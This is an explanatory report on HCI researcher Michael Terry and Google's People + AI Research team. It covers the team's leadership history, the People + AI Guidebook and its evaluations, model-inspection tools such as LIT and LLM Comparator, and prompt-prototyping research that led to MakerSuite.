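# Michael Terry at Google's People + AI Research team and its influence on human-centered AI practice

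## Michael Terry and the People + AI Research team at Google

Michael Terry is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. He joined Google in December 2015 and has co-led its People + AI Research team (PAIR) with the computer scientist Lucas Dixon. The researchers Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas launched PAIR in 2017 to study and improve how people interact with artificial intelligence.

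The team works on human-centered AI, which means designing AI systems from the start around the needs, understanding and control of the people who use them. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. In recent years PAIR has worked extensively with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text, and with prompts, the plain-language instructions people give these models. For some years Google grouped the team under responsible AI, the industry's name for work that aims to make AI products fair, safe, transparent and accountable.

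As a co-leader, Terry shares responsibility for the public guidebook, interactive essays and model-inspection software that PAIR offers to practitioners, the designers, product managers and engineers who build AI products. His own research includes work on building with prompts, which led to the Google product MakerSuite. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) proposes how users can bring an AI system into line with their goals. Several of PAIR's best-known tools date from years when other people led the team, so the dates of its leadership affect how much of its influence can fairly be connected with him.

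### Career before Google

According to *About Me*, his faculty page at the University of Waterloo, Terry studied at Cornell University and Florida Tech and took his PhD at Georgia Tech's College of Computing under Beth Mynatt. He was teaching a course on user interfaces at Waterloo, in Canada, by spring 2006, and he co-founded the university's HCI research lab with Ed Lank. He described his work as a mix of HCI and design with elements of machine learning, information retrieval and crowdsourcing, so he was already familiar with combining HCI and machine learning, which PAIR later took as its subject.

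Much of his research at Waterloo dealt with feature-rich software, such as image editors, which has so many commands that few users know them all. Users may not find a command because they don't know its name, as when someone who wants a black-and-white photograph doesn't know to look for "desaturate". In 2011 Terry, his doctoral student Adam Fourney and a third author published a paper on query-feature graphs, which link the phrases people type to describe their goals with the commands that would achieve them. A 2012 paper presented a way to extract references to buttons and menus from online documentation. A 2015 paper examined how command names and icons can lead users to choose the wrong command.

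Users of a language model write in their own words instead of searching a menu. They still have to find words that produce the result they had in mind, and they have fewer clues about what the system can do. Terry's later work on prompts is about difficulties like these. The similarity does not prove that his research on image editors led to his research on AI, but it makes the move look less abrupt than the change of technology suggests.

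Terry, Fourney and Kent Lyons founded WatchPop, a company that delivered content to smartwatches. A Google award had also paid for part of Terry's university research. He started at Google in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on December 14, 2015.

### How PAIR began

PAIR did not yet exist when Terry arrived. Wattenberg and Viégas announced it on July 10, 2017, about nineteen months later. Both specialized in data visualization, and they had worked together at IBM Research. They had just opened a small studio when Google called in 2010. Viégas told Reeve, in *Googler Fernanda Viégas Designs Human-Centered AI for Everyone*, that they thought they had landed their first big client until the callers explained that Google wanted to hire them. They later moved to Google Brain, the company's neural network research team.

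In *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) announced a new initiative to study and redesign "the ways people interact with AI systems". They divided the work by audience. Engineers and researchers needed better ways to build and understand machine learning systems. Professionals in other fields, such as doctors, farmers and musicians, needed AI that supported their work. For everyday users, the concern was whether everyone would benefit from the technology and whether people without technical training could help develop it.

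Two other commitments in that announcement shaped later work. Wattenberg and Viégas wanted PAIR to do more than publish research, and on the first day they released two free tools that help engineers examine a model's training data. They also proposed that designers treat AI as a material to work with, one that could lead to new kinds of interface as advances in computer graphics had. Research on prompts later gave designers a practical way to do this, because a prompt lets them try out an AI feature without training a model.

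PAIR started with 12 full-time staff and two visiting professors, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT, according to Engadget's *Google's 'PAIR' project wants AI and humans to get along* (2017). Viégas described it to Reeve as a "cross-Google initiative". *How we worked to make AI for everyone in 2018* (Viégas, Holbrook and Wattenberg, 2018) reviews the group's first full year. It lists a library of articles for designers, a symposium in Zurich, a model for predicting earthquake aftershocks that PAIR developed with Meade and Phoebe de Vries of the University of Connecticut, and the work of David Weinberger, a journalist in the Cambridge lab whose job was to explain machine learning to lay readers. Viégas, Jess Holbrook and Wattenberg all signed the review as co-founders, though accounts of PAIR's origin usually name only Viégas and Wattenberg, and Terry was not one of the founders.

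### Who led the team, and when

Meredith Ringel Morris led PAIR after Wattenberg and Viégas and before Dixon and Terry. Wattenberg and Viégas, the team's founders, were still its co-leads in February 2020, according to Posit's *Data, visualization, and designing AI* (2020), a notice for a talk they gave, which also places PAIR within Google Brain. By May 2022 Morris was Director of People + AI Research, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2022). She had come from Microsoft Research, where she founded a group for research on accessibility, and was already prominent in HCI.

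Morris's time as director ended within a year. According to a biography at Stanford University, she left to become a principal scientist in Google Brain. She must have moved before April 2023, when Google Brain ceased to exist as a separate unit. On May 18, 2023, Dixon and Terry (2023) signed as the team's co-leads in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, a review of its recent work.

These dates show only the period in which each change happened. The founders gave up the lead between February 2020 and May 2022, and Morris left the directorship between May 2022 and April 2023. Dixon and Terry may have become co-leads well before they signed as such. "Director" and "co-lead" are different titles, and the two men could have been running PAIR's research from day to day while Morris was director. But Terry's leadership cannot be credited with the tools and guidance that PAIR published in its first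 two and a half years, because Wattenberg and Viégas were leading it then.

The earlier leaders stayed involved after the new ones took over. Wattenberg, Dixon and Morris co-wrote Terry's 2023 alignment paper, which brought together a founder, a former director and both co-leads. Wattenberg and Viégas became professors at Harvard, where they run a lab together, and both kept positions at Google. In his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Wattenberg says he is still a part-time member of PAIR.

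### What Dixon, Terry and Cai work on

Dixon came to PAIR from Jigsaw, a Google unit concerned with online threats and abuse, where he was chief scientist and co-founded Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. His doctoral research at Edinburgh was on automating mathematical reasoning. According to Google Research's *Lucas Dixon*, he now works mainly on visualization, interpretability and control, and chiefly studies language models. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Control here means giving people a practical way to change what a model does. For example, a 2022 paper of Dixon's argues that recommendation systems could store a user's tastes as ordinary sentences, which the user could read and correct.

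Terry's research starts from the person using the system. By 2024 he was doing this research with Carrie Cai, according to his conference profile on Researchr, *Michael Terry*. Cai joined Google as an HCI research scientist in October 2017, after a PhD at MIT. Cai's early papers covered tools that help doctors search for similar medical images and ways to introduce doctors to an AI assistant. Cai has since become manager and area lead for human-AI interaction within PAIR, so much of the work that outsiders might attribute to Terry alone also involves a second senior researcher.

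Two studies listed on Google Research's *Michael Terry* page illustrate the approach. In one, Terry and his co-authors asked 12 people who communicate through speech devices to try live suggestions from a language model. The participants used it to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. They thought the suggestions could save them time and effort, but they also cared that the phrases sounded like their own, which measuring typing speed alone would not have shown.

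The other study, *The Prompt Artists*, used interviews, observation and a survey to examine prolific users of models that make images from written descriptions. The researchers found that these users prized originality and looked for unusual vocabulary to achieve it, for instance on architecture blogs. Some wrote templates with gaps for other people to fill in. This is the vocabulary problem from Terry's Waterloo years, but these users had made the search for the right words part of their art.

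Most of the user studies on Terry's list had between five and sixteen participants. Small studies like these are common in HCI, where researchers often want to watch closely how people use a new tool. They can reveal a difficulty that designers overlooked or suggest why a feature helps, but they cannot establish how common the difficulty is or whether a finished product serves its users better.

Dixon's work and Terry's differ mainly in emphasis, and some papers belong to both. One is a 2024 survey of 51 industry professionals who were trying to build language models into software. It collected 134 cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. The constraints included a fixed format or length, a particular style, and an assurance that the model would not make things up.

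The review that Dixon and Terry published in May 2023 also combined two kinds of work. They observed that people who write prompts are "essentially programming without using a programming language", and they described editing tools that would give those people some of the help that programmers routinely get. They also reported a method for building classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as toxic and harmless, from as few as 80 examples. With this method, a small organization could block a new form of harassment within about a day, whereas the usual approach meant collecting millions of examples over months or years. The classifier work was close to what Dixon had done at Jigsaw. Their stated inspiration for the year was "changing the way people think about what THEY can do with AI". The first tools, at the launch in 2017, were for engineers, but the focus had since shifted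 towards people who would never train a model themselves.

### PAIR's place inside Google

The team began within Google Brain. By the time Morris was director, it belonged to the Responsible AI organization in Google Research, according to Google Research's *Meredith Ringel Morris*. That kept it out of the first of two large reorganizations, in April 2023, when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, to form Google DeepMind. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, which from then on reported to James Manyika. A month later, Dixon and Terry still described PAIR as part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research.

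The second reorganization came in April 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other teams with related duties had recently moved to the company's central Trust and Safety division. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the aim was clearer accountability and a stronger exchange between the people who make models, the products and their users. He did not name PAIR, but given the team's position the year before, it very likely moved with the Responsible AI teams. Dixon and Cai both later listed Google DeepMind as their employer, and Wattenberg writes of "Google DeepMind's PAIR".

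In principle, the move suited PAIR, which studies how people use models, because it put the team in the same organization as the engineers who train them. It is unclear whether the team gained more say over those models. Pichai explained why he was moving the teams but not what any of them would do differently, and there is no public record of PAIR's size after the move or of any change in its agenda.

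Google DeepMind changed again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis stopped running it day to day and became its chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Some DeepMind teams moved back into the main company at the same time, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned PAIR, so its place in the company since then is uncertain.

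The firmest evidence for 2026 is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026), a study of mathematicians working with an AI system, published in May. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dixon co-wrote it, all three with Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Terry is not a co-author, although the study cites his alignment paper. The latest dated record of him as co-lead is the 2024 conference profile, and such profiles can go years without an update.

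## The People + AI Guidebook and PAIR's tools for inspecting models

Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook*, published on May 8, 2019, is a free online manual that helps designers and product managers take a human-centered approach to AI. Its advice is based on academic research and the experience of outside experts and Google's product teams. Google Design's *AI and Design* lists Jess Holbrook, a PAIR lead, as one of the Guidebook's creators. A second edition followed on May 18, 2021. The earliest dated record of Terry as co-lead is from May 18, 2023. Both editions name only the team as author, so they do not show whether Terry contributed to either.

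The six chapters follow the order of product development. They begin with users' needs and the definition of success, then move to collecting and evaluating data. The chapter on mental models covers users' beliefs about how a system works and how to prepare them for changes in its behavior. The remaining chapters cover explanations and trust, feedback and user control, and what should happen after an error. Each chapter has a worksheet.

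For the second edition, Google PAIR added design patterns, which are short pieces of advice about a single decision, with examples. Readers can look them up by question, such as how to explain an AI system to users. The edition also included a workshop kit. The *Workshop Facilitator's Guide* contains a two-day agenda and shorter options, and teams can run the whole workshop by video call.

Google PAIR's *Case Studies* covers five products: Google Photos, Google Flights, the children's reading app Read Along, the comment filter Tune, and a biomedical research tool from BenchSci. PAIR says the design work was done "with or in the spirit of the Guidebook". The case studies illustrate the Guidebook's advice but do not prove that it led to the designs.

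### Deciding whether a product needs AI

In one pattern, PAIR advises teams to check that a product needs AI before building it. Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook* applies this advice to an imaginary app for watching movies. The app lists new releases by date, sorts its catalogue by genre and has a search box. Its makers want to add personal recommendations and think AI might be a good way to do it.

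The app's makers first look at how people use it now and what would improve it. They then compare their idea with two lists. The first covers tasks that suit AI, such as recommending different content to different people, predicting events, understanding language and recognizing images. The second covers cases where a fixed rule may work better, because people need predictable behavior or complete transparency, or would rather do the task themselves. Personal recommendations suit AI because viewers with different tastes need different suggestions. The list of new releases doesn't need AI, since sorting by date works for everyone. Finally, the makers ask whether recommendations would improve on what the app already offers, and they expect them to save viewers time as the catalogue grows.

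That decision means the makers need records of what people watched, finished and rated. Google advises them to keep reviews with spelling mistakes and emojis in the training data, because real users will write that way. To explain a recommendation, they show three popular reviews and highlight the most positive words, instead of describing the whole model. They rank the suggestions by how likely the viewer is to enjoy them and leave out numerical scores. If the app suggests a movie that a viewer has already seen and disliked, the viewer can give feedback and find out how the app will use it.

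The advice is practical, but the pattern mainly helps teams test an idea they already have for an AI feature. It gives much less help to people who don't yet know where AI could be useful, and practitioners later made this one of their main criticisms of the Guidebook.

### How practitioners use the Guidebook

According to Google, more than a quarter of a million people had used the Guidebook by May 2021, though the company did not explain how it counted them. The number suggests a wide reach but doesn't show how readers used the advice. To find out, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams in 14 organizations for *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*.

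Sixteen of the 31 participants worked at Google. Nearly all participants were designers, user researchers or product managers, and none were engineers or data scientists. All of them had already used the Guidebook, so the sample probably favors people who like guidelines. PAIR was also partly examining its own work. The team carried out the study with funding from Google Research, Wattenberg and Viégas were co-authors, and two authors had helped develop industry guidelines, though those two did not conduct the interviews. Terry was not an author, but the study cites a 2021 paper by Cai, Terry and three others on how introductory materials for AI assistants can help people from different professions work together.

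Participants used the Guidebook to design products, as PAIR intended, but they also used it to teach and persuade their colleagues. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines and treated the Guidebook as a benchmark. A few participants built internal courses around its chapters, and one gave a talk based on it to an audience of 60 to 80 designers and product managers. Others valued the shared vocabulary, because colleagues had been using the same words for different things.

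The Guidebook also helped people win arguments, because a recommendation was more persuasive when it was based on a published principle than when it looked like one designer's taste. When one user researcher's data scientist colleagues doubted that findings from interviews would apply more widely, the researcher cited the Guidebook alongside academic research. This influence depends partly on Google's reputation, and a citation can settle a dispute before anyone has tested whether the recommendation suits the product.

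Teams outside the study adapted the Guidebook too. *When AI Was Still a Feature*, a newsletter essay, describes a 2020 design framework for clinical trials software that came largely from PAIR's advice.

One product manager in the study used the Guidebook to check that machine learning was solving a problem people actually had. To explain why this matters, the manager described a data science team that had been trying to predict when all the relevant results of a search would have loaded, so that the search could stop. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results. Another participant rarely had the chance to question whether machine learning was needed, because that decision had often been made before a project reached them.

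Participants spoke most about explanations and trust, and only a few used the chapter on data. Most participants worked with models that others had trained. Of the 20 not in lead roles, only three had helped collect the initial training data. Many participants also found the examples too general. A designer working on medical diagnosis, for instance, wanted examples from medical imaging.

The Guidebook's most serious gap was at the start of a project. Participants found it useful for improving an existing design, but it gave them little help finding a problem that suited AI. Some made their own aids. One designer worked with data scientists on a chart that divided AI's abilities into discovery, recommendation, prediction and automation, with examples of what each could do for a business. Another team found that a similar chart let designers join discussions that previously only the machine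 learning specialists could follow.

Participants often believed that the Guidebook had improved their products, but several found the effect hard to measure. Yildirim and colleagues relied on what participants remembered and did not compare products made with and without the advice. Their study is good evidence that practitioners used the Guidebook in varied ways, but much weaker evidence that it helped the people who used the resulting products.

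### Comparison with Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft and Apple offered advice similar to PAIR's. Their guidelines and Google's all came out in May and June 2019. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorted the three sets into common categories and measured how much of each company's advice fell into each.

| | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
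|---|---|---|---|
| Number of guidelines | 18 | 113 | 59 |
| Organized by | Stages of a user's interaction with the product | Concepts for developers to keep in mind | What goes into a system and what comes out |
| Basis | More than 168 candidate guidelines, followed by a study with practitioners | Product teams' experience and academic research | Apple's existing design principles |
| Distinctive emphasis | Users' mental models | Training data and the training process | A smooth user experience |

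It is easier to check a finished design against Microsoft's short list. "Support efficient correction", for example, means making it easy for people to edit or recover from the system's mistakes. Microsoft was also the only one of the three companies to explain in detail how it developed and tested its guidelines. Adam Fourney, Terry's former doctoral student at Waterloo, helped write them. PAIR's longer manual has more room for explanation and background, but PAIR did not publish a comparable test with practitioners.

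Google's guidance stood out for its attention to data and training, which Microsoft and Apple barely covered. But practitioners in the 2023 interviews used the data chapter least. The advice may be sound but unsuited to its main readers, designers and product managers, who seldom collect training data. Engineers might have found it more useful, but the interviews did not include any. Teams that build on a ready-made language model need advice on training even less, although they still need good data for testing.

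All three companies gave little space to fairness. Wright and colleagues found only seven guidelines on it, many of them vague, such as "Commit to fairness". The practitioners who spoke to Yildirim and colleagues also had trouble reducing bias and lacked precise words for it. *The rulebook for designing AI experiences* (Czerna, 2026) describes research that found a similar weakness when it compared Microsoft's guidelines and PAIR's patterns with the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. The Guidebook is therefore stronger on helping people understand and control a product than on ensuring that it treats different groups fairly.

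### Updating the advice for generative AI

PAIR wrote the first two editions mainly for systems that classify, rank or predict. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and the same request can produce a different result each time. IBM researchers argued in 2024 that most existing guidelines, including PAIR's, did not fully fit these systems, as Czerna explains. Designers now had to help people shape a result as well as judge it. A viewer can ignore a bad movie recommendation, but someone drafting a report with a language model needs ways to steer the draft and find errors that sound plausible.

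Traffic to the Guidebook rose by 560% between February and August 2023, when companies were rushing to build generative AI products, according to Czerna. The size of this increase is hard to judge without the number of visitors, and a visit doesn't show that a reader found a useful answer.

PAIR had revised the Guidebook by May 2024. In Google for Developers' *Best practices for designing generative AI products* (2024), a talk at the company's I/O conference, Sally Limb and Mahima Pushkarna, a co-author of the interview study, presented advice from the "recently updated" edition. Terry and Dixon led PAIR in this period, so they share responsibility for the revision as managers, but there is no sign that Terry wrote it.

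Five general principles appear to be new since 2021. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces them, and Principles.design's *PAIR AI Design Principles* has a shorter version of the same five. PAIR advises teams to:

- give users a suitable degree of control over which tasks they hand to the AI and how it carries them out;
- prepare and test the system for the ways people really use it, including tasks the team did not expect;
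- keep revising safety measures as the technology and its users change;
- adapt the system in response to feedback;
- support the parts of work and play that people enjoy, since AI does not always save time or money.

The first of these matters more when an AI can carry out a long task than when it suggests a movie. PAIR has also widened its advice on feedback. In the 2021 pattern, it encouraged teams to collect users' complaints and improve the model. In the newer principle, it adds that users change their habits in response to the AI, so a team has to watch for changes in both the users and the model.

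In April 2026, Czerna found 23 patterns in the Guidebook, organized around the questions PAIR had introduced in 2021. Czerna said the work on generative AI still had "more questions than answers". The current version therefore combines newer principles with patterns that PAIR first wrote for an earlier kind of system.

### Tools for inspecting models

A team can follow the Guidebook closely and still not know how its own model behaves. Google PAIR's *We are Designers* describes the open-source software PAIR builds to help teams find out, along with its interactive lessons for a wider audience.

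The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) runs in a web browser and lets people examine a model's predictions one at a time or in groups. Google released it in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool, and Terry was not an author of the paper that introduced it. Suppose an engineer has a model that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative. An inspection might go as follows:

1. The engineer connects the model and a set of reviews to LIT, then selects a mistake. The model has labeled "not a bad film at all" as negative.
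2. LIT colors each word according to its estimated influence on the prediction. The word "bad" stands out, while "not" has almost no color.
3. The engineer suspects that the model is ignoring "not", deletes the word and runs the model again. The prediction barely changes, which supports the suspicion.
4. The engineer selects every review that contains "not" and compares the model's accuracy on those reviews with its accuracy overall. A large difference would mean that the fault is common.
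5. After retraining the model, the engineer loads the old and new versions together to check that the correction worked and did not cause new mistakes.

The colors are not enough on their own, because they are estimates and different ways of calculating them can highlight different words. Editing the review is a direct test. Google recommends LIT for investigating single predictions, as in this example, and for pre-launch checks, fairness tests and model comparisons.

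A request for an email or a summary has many acceptable answers, unlike a request to label a movie review. Developers therefore often give the same prompts to two language models and have another model judge which answer is better and explain why. LLM Comparator, which PAIR researchers introduced in 2024, shows the two answers side by side with the judge's score. It breaks the scores down by type of prompt and groups the judge's reasons into themes, such as better organization or greater accuracy.

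The breakdown can change a team's decision. Suppose a new model wins 120 of 200 comparisons, or 60%. If it won 100 of 140 writing tasks but only 20 of 60 coding tasks, a team building a coding assistant would do better with the old model. LLM Comparator cannot make the judging model reliable. If that model tends to pick longer answers, the totals will reflect that bias, so people still need to read some of the answers. Terry and Dixon co-wrote the paper on LLM Comparator, so Terry is more directly connected to this tool than to the Guidebook or LIT.

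PAIR's AI Explorables are lessons on machine learning with pictures that readers can manipulate. *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* deals with models that give wrong answers with high confidence. This matters for the Guidebook's advice on showing confidence, because a confidence score can mislead people if it is just as high when the model is wrong.

The proposed remedy is to average the predictions of several models, together called an ensemble. For example, four models might be trained to tell cats from dogs, each from a different random starting point. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, they put the probability of "dog" at 98%, 96%, 97% and 97%, an average of 97%. For a photograph of a fox, an animal absent from their training data, they must still divide the probability between "cat" and "dog", and they give "dog" 98%, 6%, 91% and 5%. Each prediction looks confident,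 but the average is 50%, a sign that the ensemble is uncertain. The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If all four gave the fox a 96% chance of being a dog, the average would be just as misleading. Running four models also takes about four times as much computing as running one.

The Data Cards Playbook helps teams document the data that a model learns from. A data card is a structured summary of where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, and which uses it is suited to. The playbook provides templates and group exercises for deciding what readers of the card need to know. Pushkarna was the lead author of the 2022 paper on data cards, which Terry did not co-author.

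It is unclear which of these tools PAIR still maintains in 2026, because Google PAIR describes its open-source tools only as a group and doesn't give the status of LIT or LLM Comparator. There is better evidence that the Guidebook is maintained, since Czerna counted it in April among three "relatively well-maintained" sets of guidelines. Engineers can keep using the published code even if PAIR stops updating it, but they may then have to adapt it to newer models themselves.

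## Building AI prototypes with prompts: from PromptMaker to MakerSuite

Designers usually test an idea by making a rough version and watching people use it. This was hard with machine learning because the behavior they most wanted to test did not exist until someone had collected data and trained a model. Terry, Cai and their colleagues at PAIR studied whether language models could remove that obstacle.

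Suppose a designer wants a feature that cleans up automatic captions by deleting hesitations and repeated words. Before language models, a working version required a large set of messy captions paired with clean ones, an engineer to train a model on them and a server to run it. Designers often made do with static drawings or a colleague who secretly played the part of the AI. With a language model, the designer can type two or three example pairs, such as "so the, um, the train leaves at nine" and "The train leaves at nine", followed by a new messy caption. The model continues the pattern by writing the clean version, so the designer doesn't need a large dataset or a custom model. *PromptMaker* (Jiang, Olson and colleagues, 2022) called this prompt-based prototyping.

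### What PromptMaker's users found

PromptMaker was an internal Google tool for writing and testing such prompts. Users could write a prompt freely or enter one example per row, and the tool joined the rows into a single prompt. They could put a placeholder where the input would go, try the prompt on different inputs and compare several outputs. A slider controlled how random the outputs were, and a gallery let people share their prompts.

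Jiang and colleagues studied eleven Google employees. Eight of them, mostly designers, spent three weeks in August 2021 trying out product ideas and produced eight prototypes. One wrote reading-comprehension questions about a paragraph, and another introduced a celebrity in the style of a podcast host. The other three employees were engineers who had spent several months using prompts to build features for creative writers, and they took part in a one-hour workshop.

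Participants valued the speed most. One sketched an idea in 20 minutes instead of writing a long document about it, and another guessed that the work went four times as fast. They also learned what was feasible by trying the model directly. One participant found that the model defined words easily but could not reliably classify the scientific method used in a passage, and that it could invent characters for a game but not new rules. A designer with a working example could approach an engineer without asking for time on an untested idea.

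Writing a prompt that worked was harder than it looked. One participant wanted example sentences for vocabulary words. A plain request to use the word in a sentence worked poorly, but an unfinished line beginning "The sentence that uses the word" worked well. That makes sense for a model that continues text, but it puzzled people who wrote to the model as they would to a colleague. Later models follow direct requests much better, so this problem has largely gone away.

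Other difficulties have lasted longer. Participants had to think up good examples, and the model sometimes copied them too closely. One person supplied tourist descriptions of Seattle as samples of a style and could not stop the model from writing about Seattle. Outputs also varied from run to run, so people could not tell whether a change to the prompt had helped or they had been lucky. "I just kind of eyeball it," one said. PAIR's later LLM Comparator addresses part of this problem. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024), a study of software teams, found people still working by trial and error. Some teams kept revising a simple prompt, while others started with the text they wanted and worked back to a prompt that would produce it.

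According to the PromptMaker paper, Terry proposed the initial study design, conducted user studies, gave scientific advice and helped with the writing. Cai guided the research and wrote much of the paper, and Ellen Jiang and Edwin Toh led the engineering.

Participants had also wanted to connect their prompts to the screens they were designing. PAIR responded with PromptInfuser, an add-on for the design program Figma. According to Terry's Google Research page, 14 professional designers compared it with their usual workflow and felt that its prototypes conveyed a product idea better. Another tool, MobileMaker, lets people test a prototype on a phone and revise it in ordinary language. In a study with 16 participants, it helped uncover inputs that designers might not expect, but it may also have narrowed the testers' feedback to changes they thought the tool could make.

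### From research tool to Google product

Google launched MakerSuite, a public tool for prototyping with prompts, at its I/O conference in May 2023. Dixon and Terry wrote that month that MakerSuite "builds on" the PromptMaker research and that it shortened prototyping "from months to minutes". They gave no measurements to support this, and the only estimate of speed in the PromptMaker study was one participant's "four times". "Months to minutes" makes sense as a comparison between training a model and writing a prompt, but a prototype made in minutes may still need months of work to become a dependable product.

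In December 2023, Google renamed MakerSuite to Google AI Studio. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) lists AI Studio among the tools that have opened AI prototyping to people such as designers, writers and lawyers, and describes PromptMaker as similar to it. It is unclear how much of PAIR's design remains in AI Studio in 2026.

MakerSuite is the best-documented case of Terry's research feeding into a Google product, though the main evidence comes from the team itself. Dixon and Terry wrote that PAIR "contributed to" MakerSuite, so other teams may have contributed too, and they did not say which features came from PromptMaker. Google might have built such a tool without PAIR, since OpenAI already offered a web page for trying prompts, which *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) called the standard online interface for language models. PAIR's research probably affected MakerSuite's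 design and timing more than Google's decision to build it.

Prototyping with prompts has spread widely. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (2025), a review of 38 studies, found it to be a dominant pattern. Many groups were working on prompts by then, so this is weak evidence of PAIR's influence.

### Splitting a task into steps

A single prompt can ask for too much at once. Wu, Terry and Cai used the example of feedback on a talk by someone called Alex, whose slides had too much text, whose argument wandered and who did not engage the audience. They asked a language model to make the feedback friendlier and add suggestions for every problem. It wrote a rather impersonal paragraph that did not cover all three. They then divided the job into a chain of three prompts for the same model:

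1. Split the feedback into a list of separate problems.
2. Suggest improvements for each problem.
3. Combine the problems and suggestions into one friendly paragraph.

The output of each step becomes the input of the next, and the user can edit it in between. For example, a user who dislikes a suggestion can delete it after the second step, before it reaches the final paragraph.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea with 20 people at a large software company. Each person did one task twice, once with a chain and once with an ordinary text box, in varying order. Half rewrote the feedback to Alex, and half made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Both versions used LaMDA, a Google language model roughly comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box, and the help they got in thinking through the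 task at 6.0 and 3.6. Two raters who did not know which version produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. Participants took about as long with either version.

The blind ratings make this stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey. But the researchers had designed the chains, so part of the benefit may have come from their skill at dividing up the task. When participants could change the chains, 15 of the 20 suggested a change and 11 got one of their own working. Nine found chains harder to learn, and three preferred the text box for free exploration.

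Current models now do much of this work themselves. They can handle feedback like Alex's in one request, and as agents they divide much longer jobs into steps without a person designing the chain. The quality gain that Wu and colleagues measured has therefore probably shrunk or disappeared for tasks this small. Their argument about control has held up better, because a model may plan its own steps without showing them to the user, who still needs a chance to see and remove a single bad suggestion.

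### Turning criticism into rules

People who build chatbots need control over future conversations as well as the current one. A user can tell a chatbot to ask more questions, but normally has to repeat the instruction in the next conversation. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), which Terry and Cai co-authored, presented a way to make such feedback last. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. ConstitutionMaker instead adds the principles to the prompt, without retraining the model.

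The user describes a chatbot and starts talking to it. At each turn the tool shows three possible replies, and the user can praise, criticize or rewrite any of them. A language model turns that feedback into a principle, which the user can edit. The tool then adds the principle to the chatbot's prompt. After a criticism, it also generates new replies so the user can see whether the principle worked.

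One participant told a vacation-planning bot about a week-long trip to Japan, and the bot immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. The participant objected that it had ignored the traveler's interests. The tool turned this complaint about one reply into a general principle that when a user names a place, the bot should "ask them questions about what they are interested in before providing an itinerary".

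Petridis and colleagues compared the tool with a reduced version that showed one reply at a time and left people to write their own principles. Fourteen professionals spent 20 minutes with each, and 12 preferred the full version. They wrote an average of 6.8 principles per chatbot with the full version and 4.4 with the reduced one. On seven-point scales, they rated the ease of turning feedback into principles at 5.9 for the full version and 3.9 for the reduced one, and the mental effort at 3.0 and 5.2, respectively.

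Much of the difference came from praise, which led to 40 of the 95 principles written with the full tool. That version gave people three replies to choose from, and they noticed things they liked and wrote principles to keep them. With the reduced version, they mostly wrote a principle when the bot went wrong.

Adding principles did not always improve the chatbot. After one participant praised the vacation bot for asking about budget, the resulting principle made it ask only about budget. Another participant, using the reduced version, asked for at least ten recommendations and later for only one, and the bot alternated between the two. The study measured whether the builders felt in control but did not test the finished chatbots on new users. Because the reduced version lacked both the extra replies and the automatic writing of principles, the comparison cannot show how much each helped.

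ConstitutionMaker may also have influenced a Google product, Vertex AI Studio, through a free Google software library for revising prompts. The library's PyPI page, *Model Alignment*, refers readers to the ConstitutionMaker paper for the method based on principles. Vertex AI Studio's "refine prompt" feature comes from the same library, but according to Google's *Model Alignment* page, it uses a simpler method in which a model rewrites the prompt directly from the user's criticism. Users can therefore still steer the model with feedback, but they don't get written principles that would record what they had asked for.

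Gensors, a later system that Terry co-developed, applies similar ideas to cameras. A parent might ask an AI to watch the living room and report when a toddler is "getting into mischief". Gensors helps the parent break that vague request into criteria, such as climbing on furniture or drawing on the walls, and test each one separately. It also suggests situations the parent may not have considered. In a study with 12 participants, the system revealed criteria that users had overlooked. Users also reported more control and better understanding, though feeling in control of a sensor does not mean that it detects events reliably.

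Most of the benefits reported in these studies are based on participants' own judgments after an hour or two with a tool, and Google researchers were testing systems they had designed. The participants in the PromptMaker, chain and ConstitutionMaker studies all worked in the technology industry, so a teacher or a shop owner might have found the same tools much harder to use.

### Does easier prototyping encourage careless products?

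Designers used to need data and an engineer to train a model, which slowed down bad ideas as well as good ones. They had to persuade other people that a feature was worth building, and one of those people might have objected. Jiang and colleagues warned that a prompt may work on a few examples and fail in real use, which limits what a prototype can reveal about responsible AI. They also saw that trying a model early helped people notice risks and unusual cases they might otherwise have missed.

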